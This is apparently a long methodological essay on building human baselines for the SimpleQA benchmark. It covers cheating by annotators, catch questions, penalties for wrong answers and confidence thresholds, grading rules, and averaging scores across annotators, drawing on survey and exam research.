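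Look-ups also make people seem better at judging what they know. Suppose honest annotators get 5% of questions right and 10% wrong, and abstain on the remaining 85%. They are right on a third of their attempts. If one annotator in ten instead looks everything up and gets 90% right and 10% wrong, the group as a whole gets 13.5% right and 10% wrong, so it is right on 57% of its attempts. The error rate is still 10%, so checking it alone wouldn't reveal the look-ups.

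### How many people look things up

Political scientists have studied outside help for years, because online surveys often ask factual questions about politics. Clifford and Jerit asked people in ten samples directly whether they had got help with such questions. Between 24% and 41% of students said yes, as did 13% to 14% of other adults and 4% to 7% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Clifford and Jerit's explanation for the low Mechanical Turk figures is that looking up an answer takes time workers could spend on the next paid task.

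But people don't always admit to looking answers up, so a more reliable method is to include a catch question so obscure that anyone who answers it correctly has almost certainly looked it up. Matthew Motta, Timothy Callaghan and Brianna Smith used such questions in 2017, and DeBell reports their results: 25% of Mechanical Turk workers answered one correctly, far more than had admitted to looking answers up in the earlier surveys. After a request not to look anything up, the figure fell to between 5% and 13%.

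DeBell used the same method on online panels of American adults. One catch question asked for the year in which the US Supreme Court decided *Geer v. Connecticut*, an old case that even lawyers seldom know. Depending on the study and the question, 17% to 29% of people got a catch question right when given no instruction about looking up answers, compared with 6% to 11% of those told not to. In one study, DeBell also asked people who had got the question right whether they had looked it up. Three quarters of those given no instruction admitted it, compared with 56% of those told not to.

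This complicates the evidence on promises. In an experiment that divided 845 students among four conditions, Clifford and Jerit found that asking for a promise not to use outside sources worked better than a polite request or a 30-second timer:

| Condition | Said they looked something up | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard introduction | 41.4% | 5.1 |
| Request not to look things up | 22.4% | 4.5 |
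| Request and 30-second timer | 16.4% | 4.3 |
| Request and promise | 9.5% | 4.4 |

Some students who promised not to cheat may have cheated anyway and been too ashamed to say so. Shame can't fully explain the drop in reported cheating, because scores fell too. But scores fell about as much with the timer and the plain request, so the promise's apparent advantage over them may mostly reflect reluctance to confess. DeBell tested a promise with catch questions and got mixed results. On the Supreme Court question, the promise cut correct answers from 5.6% to 1.9% in one study but made no clear difference in another. It didn't help at all on a question about the year of the Alaska Purchase treaty, but that question is a weak catch because many Americans could have learned the date at school.

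Direct observation gives similar results. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, recorded the browsing of Germans who had agreed to install tracking software. Over several survey waves, 23% looked up at least one answer, but few did so repeatedly. In an American panel that had promised not to look up answers, only 4 of 409 people did. The promise wasn't randomly assigned, and the panels differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to it.

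Each of these surveys asked a handful of questions, most of them much easier than SimpleQA's. Nobody seems to have measured how often people cheat during an hour of questions they can't answer.

### Chatbots change who cheats

Newer studies of online workers check for AI use rather than web searches. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms, limited to American participants with approval ratings above 98%. Its detection rules flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic research, and 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. About two fifths of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. The samples are small, and the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is too large for any plausible error to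 explain.

Mechanical Turk had the lowest rate of self-reported look-ups in 2016, and its workers' incentives may explain the change since then. Workers lose time by searching for answers but save time by having a chatbot fill in a survey. On a factual test with flat pay, clicking "I don't know" is faster than either, so a hurried worker answering in person would have little reason to cheat. An automated account would still answer everything, so Mechanical Turk remains a poor place to recruit.

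In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers said they had seen AI-written answers. The true share may be higher, since the more experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed them. The most common sign was the writing style, which doesn't help with short factual answers, because an answer like "KVOS-TV" looks the same whether it came from memory or from a chatbot.

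An annotator who consults a chatbot that isn't searching the web gets a language model's closed-book answers, including its mistakes. The "human" baseline then partly measures that model, which may even be the one under test.

### Comparing the safeguards

**Supervised sessions** are the best way to prevent outside help. In an earlier experiment, Clifford and Jerit randomly assigned students to answer in a laboratory or online, and the online group scored higher. According to DeBell, 11% of the online group admitted to browsing the web during the survey, compared with 1% of the laboratory group. For a baseline, a supervisor can collect phones and provide computers that open only the test page. This is practical at the scale most baselines need, since sixty people in groups of ten take six sessions. A video call with a shared screen is more convenient but less secure, because participants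 can keep a phone out of view.

**Time limits** can't stop quick look-ups without also cutting off honest people who are still thinking. DeBell cites a study in which most look-ups took only 33 to 37 seconds, and the typical student who admitted to cheating in Clifford and Jerit's surveys spent an average of 27 seconds per question. A limit of one minute per question seems reasonable, because it prevents lengthy research and, judging by the memory test with adventure games, hinders honest annotators very little.

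**Logs of pasting and tab changes** are easy to collect. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording when people leave the survey window, how they type and whether they try to paste, even if pasting is disabled. These records are better for deciding whom to examine than whom to exclude. In the German tracking data, 66% of people visited other websites during at least one survey, but only about a third of them were looking up answers. The rest were mostly on social media, email, shopping and video sites. Munzert and colleagues also tried to identify look-ups from response times and facts about the person and the question. Of the cases their model flagged, 40% were false alarms, and it missed 40% of the actual look-ups. Logs also miss people who read a question off the screen, look it up on a phone and type in a one-word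 answer.

**Catch questions** can detect outside help whichever device people use. A good one is easy to look up, almost impossible to know, hard to guess, and similar enough to the benchmark questions that people treat it the same way. For trivia champions, it has to be very obscure. Chatbots should also be able to answer it, or it will miss the people who rely on them. It helps to add one or two questions to which popular chatbots give the same wrong answer, because an annotator who also gives that answer has probably used a chatbot.

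Five catch questions among a hundred will expose nearly everyone who looks up every answer. Someone who looks up one question in ten, and finds the answer 90% of the time, has only about a 38% chance of getting any of the five right. Missing these people matters less, because they raise the average score far less. The researcher should decide before the test how many correct catch answers lead to exclusion, pay the excluded people anyway, and publish the results both with and without them.

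Catch questions can also be used to roughly correct the measured score. Nobody knows their answers from memory, so the share answered correctly estimates u × s, the part of the score that comes from looking things up. In the example above, this share would be 9%. Subtracting it from 13.5% leaves 4.5%, and dividing by 0.9, the share of annotators who were honest, gives the true 5%. The correction assumes that people look up catch questions as often and as successfully as the others. It is also imprecise with few annotators, so it is better for judging whether a baseline is badly contaminated than for correcting a contaminated score.

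The measures can be combined. In one of DeBell's studies, about 24% of people looked up the second catch question when they had no instruction, and 7% did when they had one. Adding a promise and an immediate reminder for anyone who had answered the first catch question correctly lowered the rate to 3%. An online baseline can copy this by putting a catch question in the practice round, reminding anyone who gets it right, and hiding the other catch questions among the scored ones. Even with a 3% lookup rate, a true score of 5% would be measured as 7.6% (see the table above), so a supervised room is worth the trouble when the human score is likely to be this low.

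## Allowing "I don't know" and setting the cost of a wrong answer

Annotators who follow the closed-book rule won't know most of the answers, so their results depend heavily on what they do when they don't know. If they have to guess, most of their errors will be answers they never believed.

Take an imaginary well-read annotator who works through all 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and judges their own chances perfectly:

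| Chance that the annotator's best guess is right | Questions | Right answers if they guess |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 1% | 800 | 8 |

If this annotator has to answer everything, they get 112 questions right and 888 wrong, an error rate of 88.8%. Of those errors, 792 come from the 800 questions where they knew they had no idea. Another annotator who gave the same answers but believed all of them would get the same score, so forced guessing can't show whether people know the limits of their knowledge. It also makes models look better by comparison. A model that answers half the questions wrongly would seem to make things up less than this person, who would never have volunteered most of those answers outside a test.

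### When an answer is worth giving

An "I don't know" option deals with this properly only if annotators know what a wrong answer costs. With the penalty scoring described earlier, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points. Someone whose best guess has a chance q of being right can expect to score

q × 1 − (1 − q) × p

by answering, and 0 by abstaining. Answering is better when q is greater than p(1 − q), which rearranges to

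q > p / (1 + p).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Anyone who wants the highest expected score should answer when their chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. The last column below applies the rule to a question on which the annotator has a 60% chance:

| Penalty (p) | Threshold (t) | Expected score from answering with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
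| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

To go the other way, from a desired threshold to the penalty that produces it, use p = t/(1 − t).

*A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966), a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency, worked out the best strategy for test-takers under six scoring procedures.

A scoring formula sets a confidence threshold for answering, even if nobody mentions one. For the plain correct rate, the threshold is zero because wrong answers aren't penalized. For the F-score, it is half the score itself, which annotators can't apply because they don't know their score during the test.

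### What happens when the instructions leave out the penalty

An instruction that says only "you may answer 'I don't know'" leaves all annotators to choose their own thresholds. Some will answer on a hunch and others only when they are certain. The imaginary annotator would get very different results depending on which kind of person they were (all figures in percent):

| Answers when their chance is | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
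|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 11.2 | 88.8 | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Above 20% | 10.4 | 9.6 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 17.3 |
| Above 50% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 90.0 | 74.0 | 13.5 |
| Above 90% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 7.3 |

The annotator knows the same things in every row, yet the correct rate in the first row is three times that in the last, and the difference in error rates is far larger. If half of a group answered only above 20% confidence and the other half only above 90%, the group would average 7.1% correct and 4.9% incorrect, which describes neither half. A group with a low error rate might be good at judging what it knows, or it might be reluctant to guess.

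The framing of the scoring rule can also affect people's readiness to guess, as Bereby-Meyer and colleagues found in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*. Across three experiments, they described hypothetical tests to people and asked how certain they would need to be before answering. A researcher who rewrites the instructions halfway through data collection may therefore change the abstention rate without noticing.

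### What exams show about penalties

Multiple-choice exams have penalized wrong answers for decades. A common, mild version sets the penalty so that a blind guess gains nothing on average. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so the confidence threshold for answering is 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, point out that answering is therefore never worse than leaving a question blank for someone who only wants the highest expected score. The traditional instructions discouraged guessing anyway, so a student who followed them could lose points. Budescu and Bar-Hillel also doubt that examiners can write good instructions for people who aren't fully rational or who care about something other than their score. They recommend dropping the penalty and counting only right answers.

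Their first argument doesn't apply to SimpleQA. Its questions have no list of options, so a blind guess is almost always wrong, and even a penalty of a third of a point means guessing lowers the expected score. Their second argument does apply, because annotators, like students, differ in their motives and their willingness to risk a wrong answer. But their remedy of counting only right answers won't work here. It gives the correct rate, but a baseline also has to measure how often people answer wrongly.

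Later experiments support the worry about motives. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave 406 people practice questions from American college-entrance tests in history. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions also scored lower than others who knew as much.

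It is less clear whether such caution hurts women's results in real exams. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) ran a field experiment in a microeconomics final taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university, randomly varying which questions carried a penalty for wrong answers. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and by more on those with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently from the rest but didn't get lower scores overall.

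The change in answering behaviour matters for a human baseline even where total scores stay the same, because the abstention rate is one of the results. Two groups with equal knowledge can have different correct, error and abstention rates if one has more cautious people. Stating the penalty removes variation caused by disagreement about the rules, but people still differ in their willingness to take risks, so the published baseline should describe who took part.

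### Does "I don't know" hide knowledge?

A baseline that allows abstention will understate what people know if those who abstain often know the answer, or partly know it. Political scientists have debated this for about 25 years.

In *Developing valid knowledge scales* (2001), Jeffery Mondak argues that a test with a "don't know" option partly measures willingness to guess, which varies with personality. Mondak compared ways of handling "don't know" in data from a pilot for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and from a survey around Tallahassee, Florida. He recommended multiple-choice questions that don't explicitly offer the option. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* describes a related complaint by Mondak and Belinda Creel Davis that researchers usually group "don't know" with wrong answers, on the untested assumption that both mean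 the person knows nothing.

In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock used two experiments in national surveys to test whether discouraging "don't know" would reveal more knowledge. The blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes their conclusion that discouraging the answer made the public look only slightly better informed on open-ended questions, and that the gain on multiple-choice questions was spurious because guessers sometimes pick the right option by luck. If 20 people who would have said "don't know" guess among four options instead, about five will be right.

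Other studies have reached similar conclusions by different routes:

- Sturgis, Allum and Smith, in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007), let people say "don't know" and then asked the same people for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance.
- Jessee, in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015), used a statistical model that estimates people's knowledge from their whole pattern of answers. A "don't know" indicated less knowledge than a wrong answer did, whatever the person's personality.
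- *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* draws on several studies for an estimate that about 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know" on a multiple-choice question.

If that 3% applied to SimpleQA, it would hardly matter. Of every 1,000 people, 50 might know a typical answer, and one or two of those 50 would not give it.

The exception is Mechanical Turk. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the Luskin and Bullock experiment with about 2,600 people on three online platforms. They randomly encouraged some people to guess and others to say "don't know". The *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* gives the effect of encouraging guesses, as the average change per person:

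| Platform | "Don't know" answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | −0.33 | +0.30 |
| Cooperative Congressional Election Study | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 |

On the two other platforms, people who guessed more did not get noticeably more right. On Mechanical Turk, about nine in ten of the extra answers were correct, although the margin of error is wide. Brown and Pope attribute this to workers having learned from attention checks and other quality controls to avoid mistakes, so that they abstain even when they have a good idea of the answer. Encouragement may also have led some of them to look answers up, which would produce the same pattern. Either explanation is another reason not to recruit a baseline there. Brown and Pope's explanation also suggests that warnings about poor-quality work could make other annotators hide what they know.

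Overall, the evidence is against Mondak. Most people who say "I don't know" in a survey have little knowledge that they aren't reporting. But most of these studies used multiple-choice questions about politics, which are much easier than SimpleQA's questions. The most relevant result is the slight improvement on open-ended questions, which can matter when scores are very low, since one extra percentage point raises a score of 5% by a fifth.

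People who do answer may not be sure either. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people saying "don't know" to a question explained about half of the variation in the average confidence of those who answered. On SimpleQA, where most people will abstain on most questions, many of the attempts will probably come from people who are only half sure. A small change in the threshold would add or remove those attempts.

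### Models set their own thresholds too

In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, changed its prompt for SimpleQA Verified because models differed so much in their willingness to answer. When they received only the bare question, they declined at these rates:

| Model | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% |

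Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't have scored more than 18% under those conditions, no matter how many facts it had stored. Because Epoch AI reports the share of all questions answered correctly, its ranking partly measured how readily each model abstained.

Epoch AI and its partner, Generality Labs, tested 12 models on all 1,000 questions with each of nine instructions and with no instruction. The chosen instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." It then tells the model that a wrong answer carries no penalty, that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and that it should give its single best guess. Among the models Epoch AI re-evaluated, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew the scores it had measured without the instruction.

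This suits Epoch AI's purpose, because the correct rate has a threshold of zero and the new prompt makes this clear to the model. But human scores from a test with an "I don't know" option can no longer be compared with these model scores. If the imaginary annotator answered only when more than 90% sure, their correct rate would be 3.8%, and a model that scored 8% on Epoch AI's version would seem to do about twice as well. Given the model's prompt, the same annotator would score 11.2%, which is higher than the model's score.

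That is an extreme case, because the annotator is very cautious and knows much more than they will say. The survey evidence suggests that most people's correct rates would rise much less. But their error rates would go from low to very high, whether or not they had been holding back knowledge. Error rates for people and models can't be compared if one group was forced to guess and the other was free to abstain. Both need the same instruction and the same stated penalty.

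### Putting the threshold in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold in the question itself. Their main argument is that developers who optimise for popular benchmarks end up training models to guess when uncertain. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined mark answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. A general instruction not to guess may not be enough to undo this. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

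They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. One of the paper's examples needs correcting before reuse. It pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Kalai and colleagues compare an unstated penalty to an exam that doesn't tell students how many marks they will lose for a wrong answer. Students could fairly object to being marked this way. An unstated penalty favors whichever model happens to be suitably cautious, so the models' ranking can depend on a number they weren't given. When the threshold is stated, one model can be the best at every threshold, because it can adjust its caution to match.

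Researchers can also check whether a model adjusts to the threshold. If the same model answers the same questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it should abstain more as the threshold rises, and the share of its attempts that are right should exceed the threshold each time. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testing for it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

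The proposal is about models, and the evidence that people adjust so neatly is weak. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) paid people for correct answers to political questions and a smaller sum for choosing "don't know". They randomly set the "don't know" payment at 20%, 25% or 33% of the payment for a correct answer. A person should answer only if their chance of being right is higher than that fraction, for example above 33% when "don't know" pays 33 cents and a correct answer pays a dollar. The three groups chose "don't know" 46%, 47% and 50% of the time. These rates rise with the payment, as expected, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

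People may have paid little attention to the exact amount. Or few of them may have had between a 20% and 33% chance of answering correctly, so the payment would have changed almost no one's decision. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it tested only a narrow range of thresholds.

The 46% is odd because guessing would have paid, on average, at least as well as the 20% people received for "don't know". People answered by placing a marker that covered a fifth of the scale, so even somebody with no idea could find a position with at least a 20% chance of being right. Bullock and colleagues infer that these people thought all the positions were about equally likely, but a preference for certain money or less effort would produce the same behavior. So a researcher can't assume that annotators will abstain exactly where the formula implies they should.

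### Two ways to run the test

In the simpler design, the researcher chooses one penalty, tells the annotators and the model what it is, and scores both with it. A penalty of 1 is a good default, because "more likely right than wrong" is easier to judge than "at least 90% sure". It also leaves more answers to analyse. The imaginary annotator would attempt 10 questions in 100 at a penalty of 1, but only 4 at a penalty of 9, which is too few to tell whether the attempts are reliable.

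In the closed-book instructions given earlier, the following can replace the sentence about choosing "I don't know":

> You earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose 1 point for a wrong answer, and get 0 points for "I don't know". Answer if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. Otherwise, choose "I don't know".

The model should get the same two paragraphs with every question and no further encouragement to guess or abstain. Researchers can use a practice round to check that people understand the rule. They might ask participants what they should do if they think they have a 30% chance of being right, and explain the rule again to anyone who would answer. The "I don't know" button should be beside the answer box on every screen, so that nobody has to leave a question blank to abstain.

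The points don't have to be worth money. Bonuses would make people take the penalty more seriously, but they would also tempt people to cheat and make the results depend partly on each person's attitude to financial risk.

A follow-up can also make the results comparable with Epoch AI's. After the scored part, the researcher shows each person a random 20 of the questions they abstained on and asks for a best guess, as Sturgis, Allum and Smith did in their survey. Suppose people got 5% of all questions right, abstained on 90%, and guessed correctly on 2% of the follow-up questions. If they had been required to guess, they would have gotten about 5% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8% right. The researcher should not mention the follow-up in advance, because people who expect extra work after each "I don't know" may stop choosing it.

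In a design that collects **a best guess plus a confidence rating**, annotators answer every question and state the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they are right. The researcher picks thresholds later. At a threshold of 50%, an answer with a stated confidence of 60% counts as an attempt and one with 30% as an abstention. One sitting with the imaginary annotator would supply every row of the table of thresholds above, including the one for compulsory guessing. Readers who prefer a different penalty can recalculate the results from the published data.

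Teachers have long used a similar idea. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to each option instead of marking one. The exams use a proper scoring rule, which gives students the highest expected score when they report the probabilities they really believe.

A proper rule can also sum up performance across all thresholds. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, build a family of them for systems that give an answer along with a measure of uncertainty. They start from a cost for rejecting an answer, an approach that goes back to work on character recognition in 1957, then average over all possible values of that cost. For open-ended questions, with every threshold weighted equally, their formula reduces to something easy to compute:

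cost = (confidence − outcome)² + 1 if the answer is wrong,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 80% confidence costs 0.04 if it is right and 1.64 if it is wrong. Perfect answers with full confidence average 0. Somebody who reports zero confidence every time, and so would always abstain, averages 1. The imaginary annotator averages about 0.93, only a little better than abstaining throughout, because they know so few of the answers. A person or model with an average above 1 would do better to say nothing.

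The design is tedious because most annotators would have to make up hundreds of answers they know are worthless, and bored people give careless ratings. A "no idea" button that records a confidence of zero would prevent this, although the researcher would lose the occasional lucky guess.

A confidence rating also doesn't settle whether someone would choose to answer. Someone who reports 60% confidence might still choose "I don't know" if a wrong answer lost them a point, as the more cautious participants in Baldiga's experiment suggest. The computed abstention rate shows how often people would abstain if they acted on their stated confidence. If they overestimate their chances, this rate will be too low to give them the best expected score, and it may not match how often they actually abstain.

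Confidence ratings might reduce cheating, since they let people admit doubt without admitting complete ignorance. Robert Vidigal tested this for the polling company YouGov with 2,161 people and six political questions. One version asked a multiple-choice question followed by a separate question about certainty. The other showed a statement and let people call it probably or definitely true or false. People left the survey window on an average of 0.64 questions in the first version and 0.37 in the second. But both versions asked about certainty, so the drop may come from the true-or-false format, which wouldn't work for SimpleQA. Vidigal also expected the second version to stop women from choosing "don't know" more often than men, but it didn't.

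Models can take either test. A researcher can also run a model on the same questions at several stated penalties, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier runs don't affect its answers. People remember the questions, so only their first answer to each is free of that influence, and a confidence rating is the practical way to cover several penalties. If people give a best guess and a confidence rating, the model should too. A separate run with a stated penalty can show whether the model abstains where its ratings imply it should.

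Stating the penalty for a wrong answer is better for measuring how often people and models admit that they don't know, because they actually have to decide whether to abstain. Confidence ratings are better when people disagree about the right penalty, or when the baseline will be used for comparisons that nobody has planned yet.

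## Grading the answers and averaging across annotators

Annotators return short typed answers and many "I don't know"s. The human score depends on which answers count as correct and on how the researcher combines results from annotators who know different things. Either choice can change the score by several points.

### One grader for people and models

The same grader should grade people's and models' answers, using the same instructions. If a researcher grades people's answers by hand and uses a language model to grade the models' answers, a difference in strictness between the graders will look like a difference in knowledge. Researchers should also hide from the grader whether a person or a model wrote each answer, in case it grades one group more leniently.

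*KnowMe-Bench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed both rules. It asks about the narrators of long autobiographical novels, for example how much time passed between two events or why a narrator imitates a friend's walk. Three experts with master's-level training in literature or linguistics answered with the text available. GPT-4o scored their answers and the models' answers using the same rubric, with the source of each answer hidden.

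Blind grading doesn't prevent problems elsewhere in the comparison, though. On the hardest group of questions, Wu and colleagues report 83.5 for the experts and 22.6 for the "best model", a gap of 61 points. But their detailed results include a system that scored 55.7 and 41.3 on the two tasks in that group, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

Removing names may not be enough to hide who answered, because a person might type only "sugeno" where a model writes two sentences about fuzzy logic. The simplest remedy is to ask both for only the short answer. Alternatively, the grader can extract the answer first, as *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does for a benchmark of image-based web research. Its grader extracts the final answer and accepts it immediately if it matches the reference answer. If it doesn't match, a language model gives a yes-or-no verdict. *VistaHop* also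 shuffles the order of the questions, and its judge is not one of the models tested, although it belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family as two of them.

Researchers should check the grader on people's answers as well as models'. The judge in VistaHop agreed with human labels on 90.8% of 300 model outputs. But people misspell names, use nicknames and leave out first names, and a grader that is accurate on model outputs may misgrade these answers.

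A grader that has the same faults for everyone can still affect model and human scores differently. Suppose it mistakenly accepts 2% of wrong answers. A model that attempts every question and gets 10% right and 90% wrong gains 1.8 points, while an annotator who gets 5% right, 5% wrong and abstains on the rest gains only 0.1. If the grader also rejects misspelled answers, and the annotator misspells one in ten of their right answers, the annotator loses 0.5 points and the model probably loses nothing.

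Checking by hand takes little work when people abstain so often. If 60 annotators see 100 questions each and attempt 15% of them, there are only 900 typed answers to check. Two people can grade them all without seeing the grader's decisions, then discuss the cases where they disagree.

### Rules for untidy answers

It is best to write the grading rules before anyone answers, because a researcher who has seen the answers may favour the rule that gives the more interesting result. Borderline cases are common enough to matter. He et al. had three experts examine 320 failed attempts by models, and the experts attributed 10% of the failures to ambiguous names, units, dates or levels of detail.

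The following rules suit a test with an "I don't know" button beside the answer box:

| What the annotator does | Reference answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Types "Michio Sugano" | Michio Sugeno | Correct |
| Types "Sugeno" | Michio Sugeno | Correct, unless the surname could mean someone else relevant |
| Types "Sugeno, but I'm guessing" | Michio Sugeno | Correct |
| Types "Sugeno or Zadeh" | Michio Sugeno | Incorrect |
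| Types "Malia" | Malia and Sasha | Incorrect |
| Types "Malia, can't remember the other" | Malia and Sasha | Incorrect |
| Types "no idea" | Any | Not attempted |
| Sees the question but runs out of time and leaves it blank | Any | Not attempted, with a separate count |
| Never reaches the question | Any | Missing, so left out of the rates |

A misspelled name should count as correct when it clearly refers to the right person. The grading instructions that Ko and colleagues use for KoSimpleQA accept "Hyoong Won Choong" for Hyung Won Chung. Dates and numbers need a stricter rule, because an annotator who writes 1958 instead of 1985 may have mistyped it or may believe it.

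The rules for partial answers and answers that name two candidates are stricter than those of SimpleQA Verified, which can treat both as abstentions. They are stricter because an annotator who could have clicked "I don't know" but typed something else has chosen to attempt the question. A researcher who uses these rules has to regrade the models' answers the same way and can't use published model scores. If the baseline is meant for comparison with published scores, the benchmark's own rules are the better choice, despite their oddities.

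Grading rules can treat rough numbers oddly. In an example from the KoSimpleQA instructions, the reference answer is 120,000 and anything from 118,000 to 122,000 is correct. "100k" is graded as incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded as not attempted, because it supposedly neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. An annotator could therefore avoid a penalty by adding "around". Giving annotators an answer box that accepts only digits, and instructing models to give a single number, avoids the problem.

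The KoSimpleQA instructions have no rule for blanks, presumably because models nearly always write something. People leave blanks for several reasons, and counting a missing answer as an abstention can change the score a lot. If someone gets 5 of the first 50 questions right and then goes home, their correct rate is 10% of the questions they saw, but 2.5% if the researcher counts the other 150 as abstentions. Leaving those questions out could also skew the baseline, since people who know very little may be the most likely to give up. The published baseline should therefore include the number of people who left early and their scores up to that point.

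### When "not attempted" hides wrong answers

Ko and colleagues found that the standard grading instructions labelled too many failures "not attempted". They describe three kinds:

- **Invented excuses.** Asked for the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, a model replied that there were no clear records. There are, and the answer is the soprano Sumi Jo.
- **Answers to something else.** Asked for the courtesy name of a Korean painter, a model named the wrong painter and gave no courtesy name at all.
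- **Gibberish.** Asked which piece the pianist Seong-jin Cho won the Chopin Competition with, a model produced broken text in a mixture of languages.

Ko and colleagues added examples of such failures to the grader's instructions, along with a rule that an answer counts as "not attempted" only if it plainly admits ignorance and offers no guess or explanation. The grader's agreement with human experts on whether answers were incorrect or not attempted rose from 75.27% with the old instructions to 97.58% with the new ones.

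This is a large improvement, but it comes from the answers of one model, the reasoning version of HCX SEED-14B. OpenAI's check of its own grader found only two disputed grades in 300. The two results are compatible because OpenAI checked all three grades on a different set of answers, while Ko and colleagues examined the hardest distinction on the output of a fairly small model. A grader's reliability can vary between respondents, which is another reason to test it on the annotators' answers.

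When a grader mistakes wrong answers for abstentions, the correct rate stays the same, but the error rate falls and correct given attempted rises. For example, suppose a model gets 10% right and 60% wrong and abstains on 30%. If the grader marks a quarter of the wrong answers as "not attempted", the error rate falls from 60% to 45%, and correct given attempted rises from 14.3% to 18.2%. This makes the model look better at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer than it is. Annotators who press a button to abstain get little benefit from this mistake, so leaving the grader uncorrected would probably bias the comparison in the models' favour.

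The repaired instructions need editing before anyone reuses them, because the new rule conflicts with examples that Ko and colleagues kept from the earlier versions. The list of "not attempted" answers still includes one that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child, and one that offers three different pairs of names. Under the new rule, both should be graded incorrect. A language model given both the rule and the examples may grade such answers inconsistently.

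### Combining several people into one score

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HEART-Bench*, show how much the method of combination matters. Their benchmark presents a fictional character's memories and a situation, then asks which of four responses that character would choose. Four psychology undergraduates each answered the same 150 questions, and individual scores ranged from 76.0% to 86.0%. Peng and colleagues summarised the answers in three ways:

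| Method | Human score | Lead over the best model (64.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four people | 80.8% | 16.8 points |
| Questions that at least three of the four got right | 82.0% | 18.0 points |
| Most popular answer among the four | 91.3% | 27.3 points |

The last two rows differ because of 14 questions on which two people chose the right answer and the other two chose different wrong ones. The right answer wins such a vote two to one to one. Votes tend to beat individuals on multiple-choice tests because people who know the answer all choose it, while the rest split their votes among the wrong options. Peng and colleagues use the mean for their headline comparison, which is the right choice, since the model answered each question only once. A vote among four people would need to be compared with a vote among four model answers.

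Pooling had a similar effect on Natural Questions, a Google benchmark in which people look for the answer to a real search query in a Wikipedia article. Combining 25 annotations of each question raised estimated human performance by about 15 points on F1, a measure that balances precision and recall. The higher figure is useful as an estimate of how well anyone could do on the task, but it overstates what a single person scores.

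He and colleagues report a mean score of 79.5% for three graduate students who each completed all 600 VistaHop tasks with web search. They also ran each model five times and averaged the results. Both averages therefore describe a typical single attempt, although the students differ in skill as well as by chance, while a model's runs differ only by chance.

Averaging is harder when people answer different questions. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, tested the understanding of implied meaning in Slovene. They sent each volunteer 50 questions drawn at random from 300, and 57 people returned complete answers. They first calculated each person's accuracy, which gives everyone equal weight. The questions are still weighted unequally, because they received 9.5 answers on average but some had as few as six.

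In the overlapping-block design suggested earlier, the 20 shared questions get 60 answers each and the other 240 get 20 each, so a plain average over all answers gives each shared question three times the weight of each of the others. Averaging the answers to each question first, and then averaging over the questions, gives every question equal weight.

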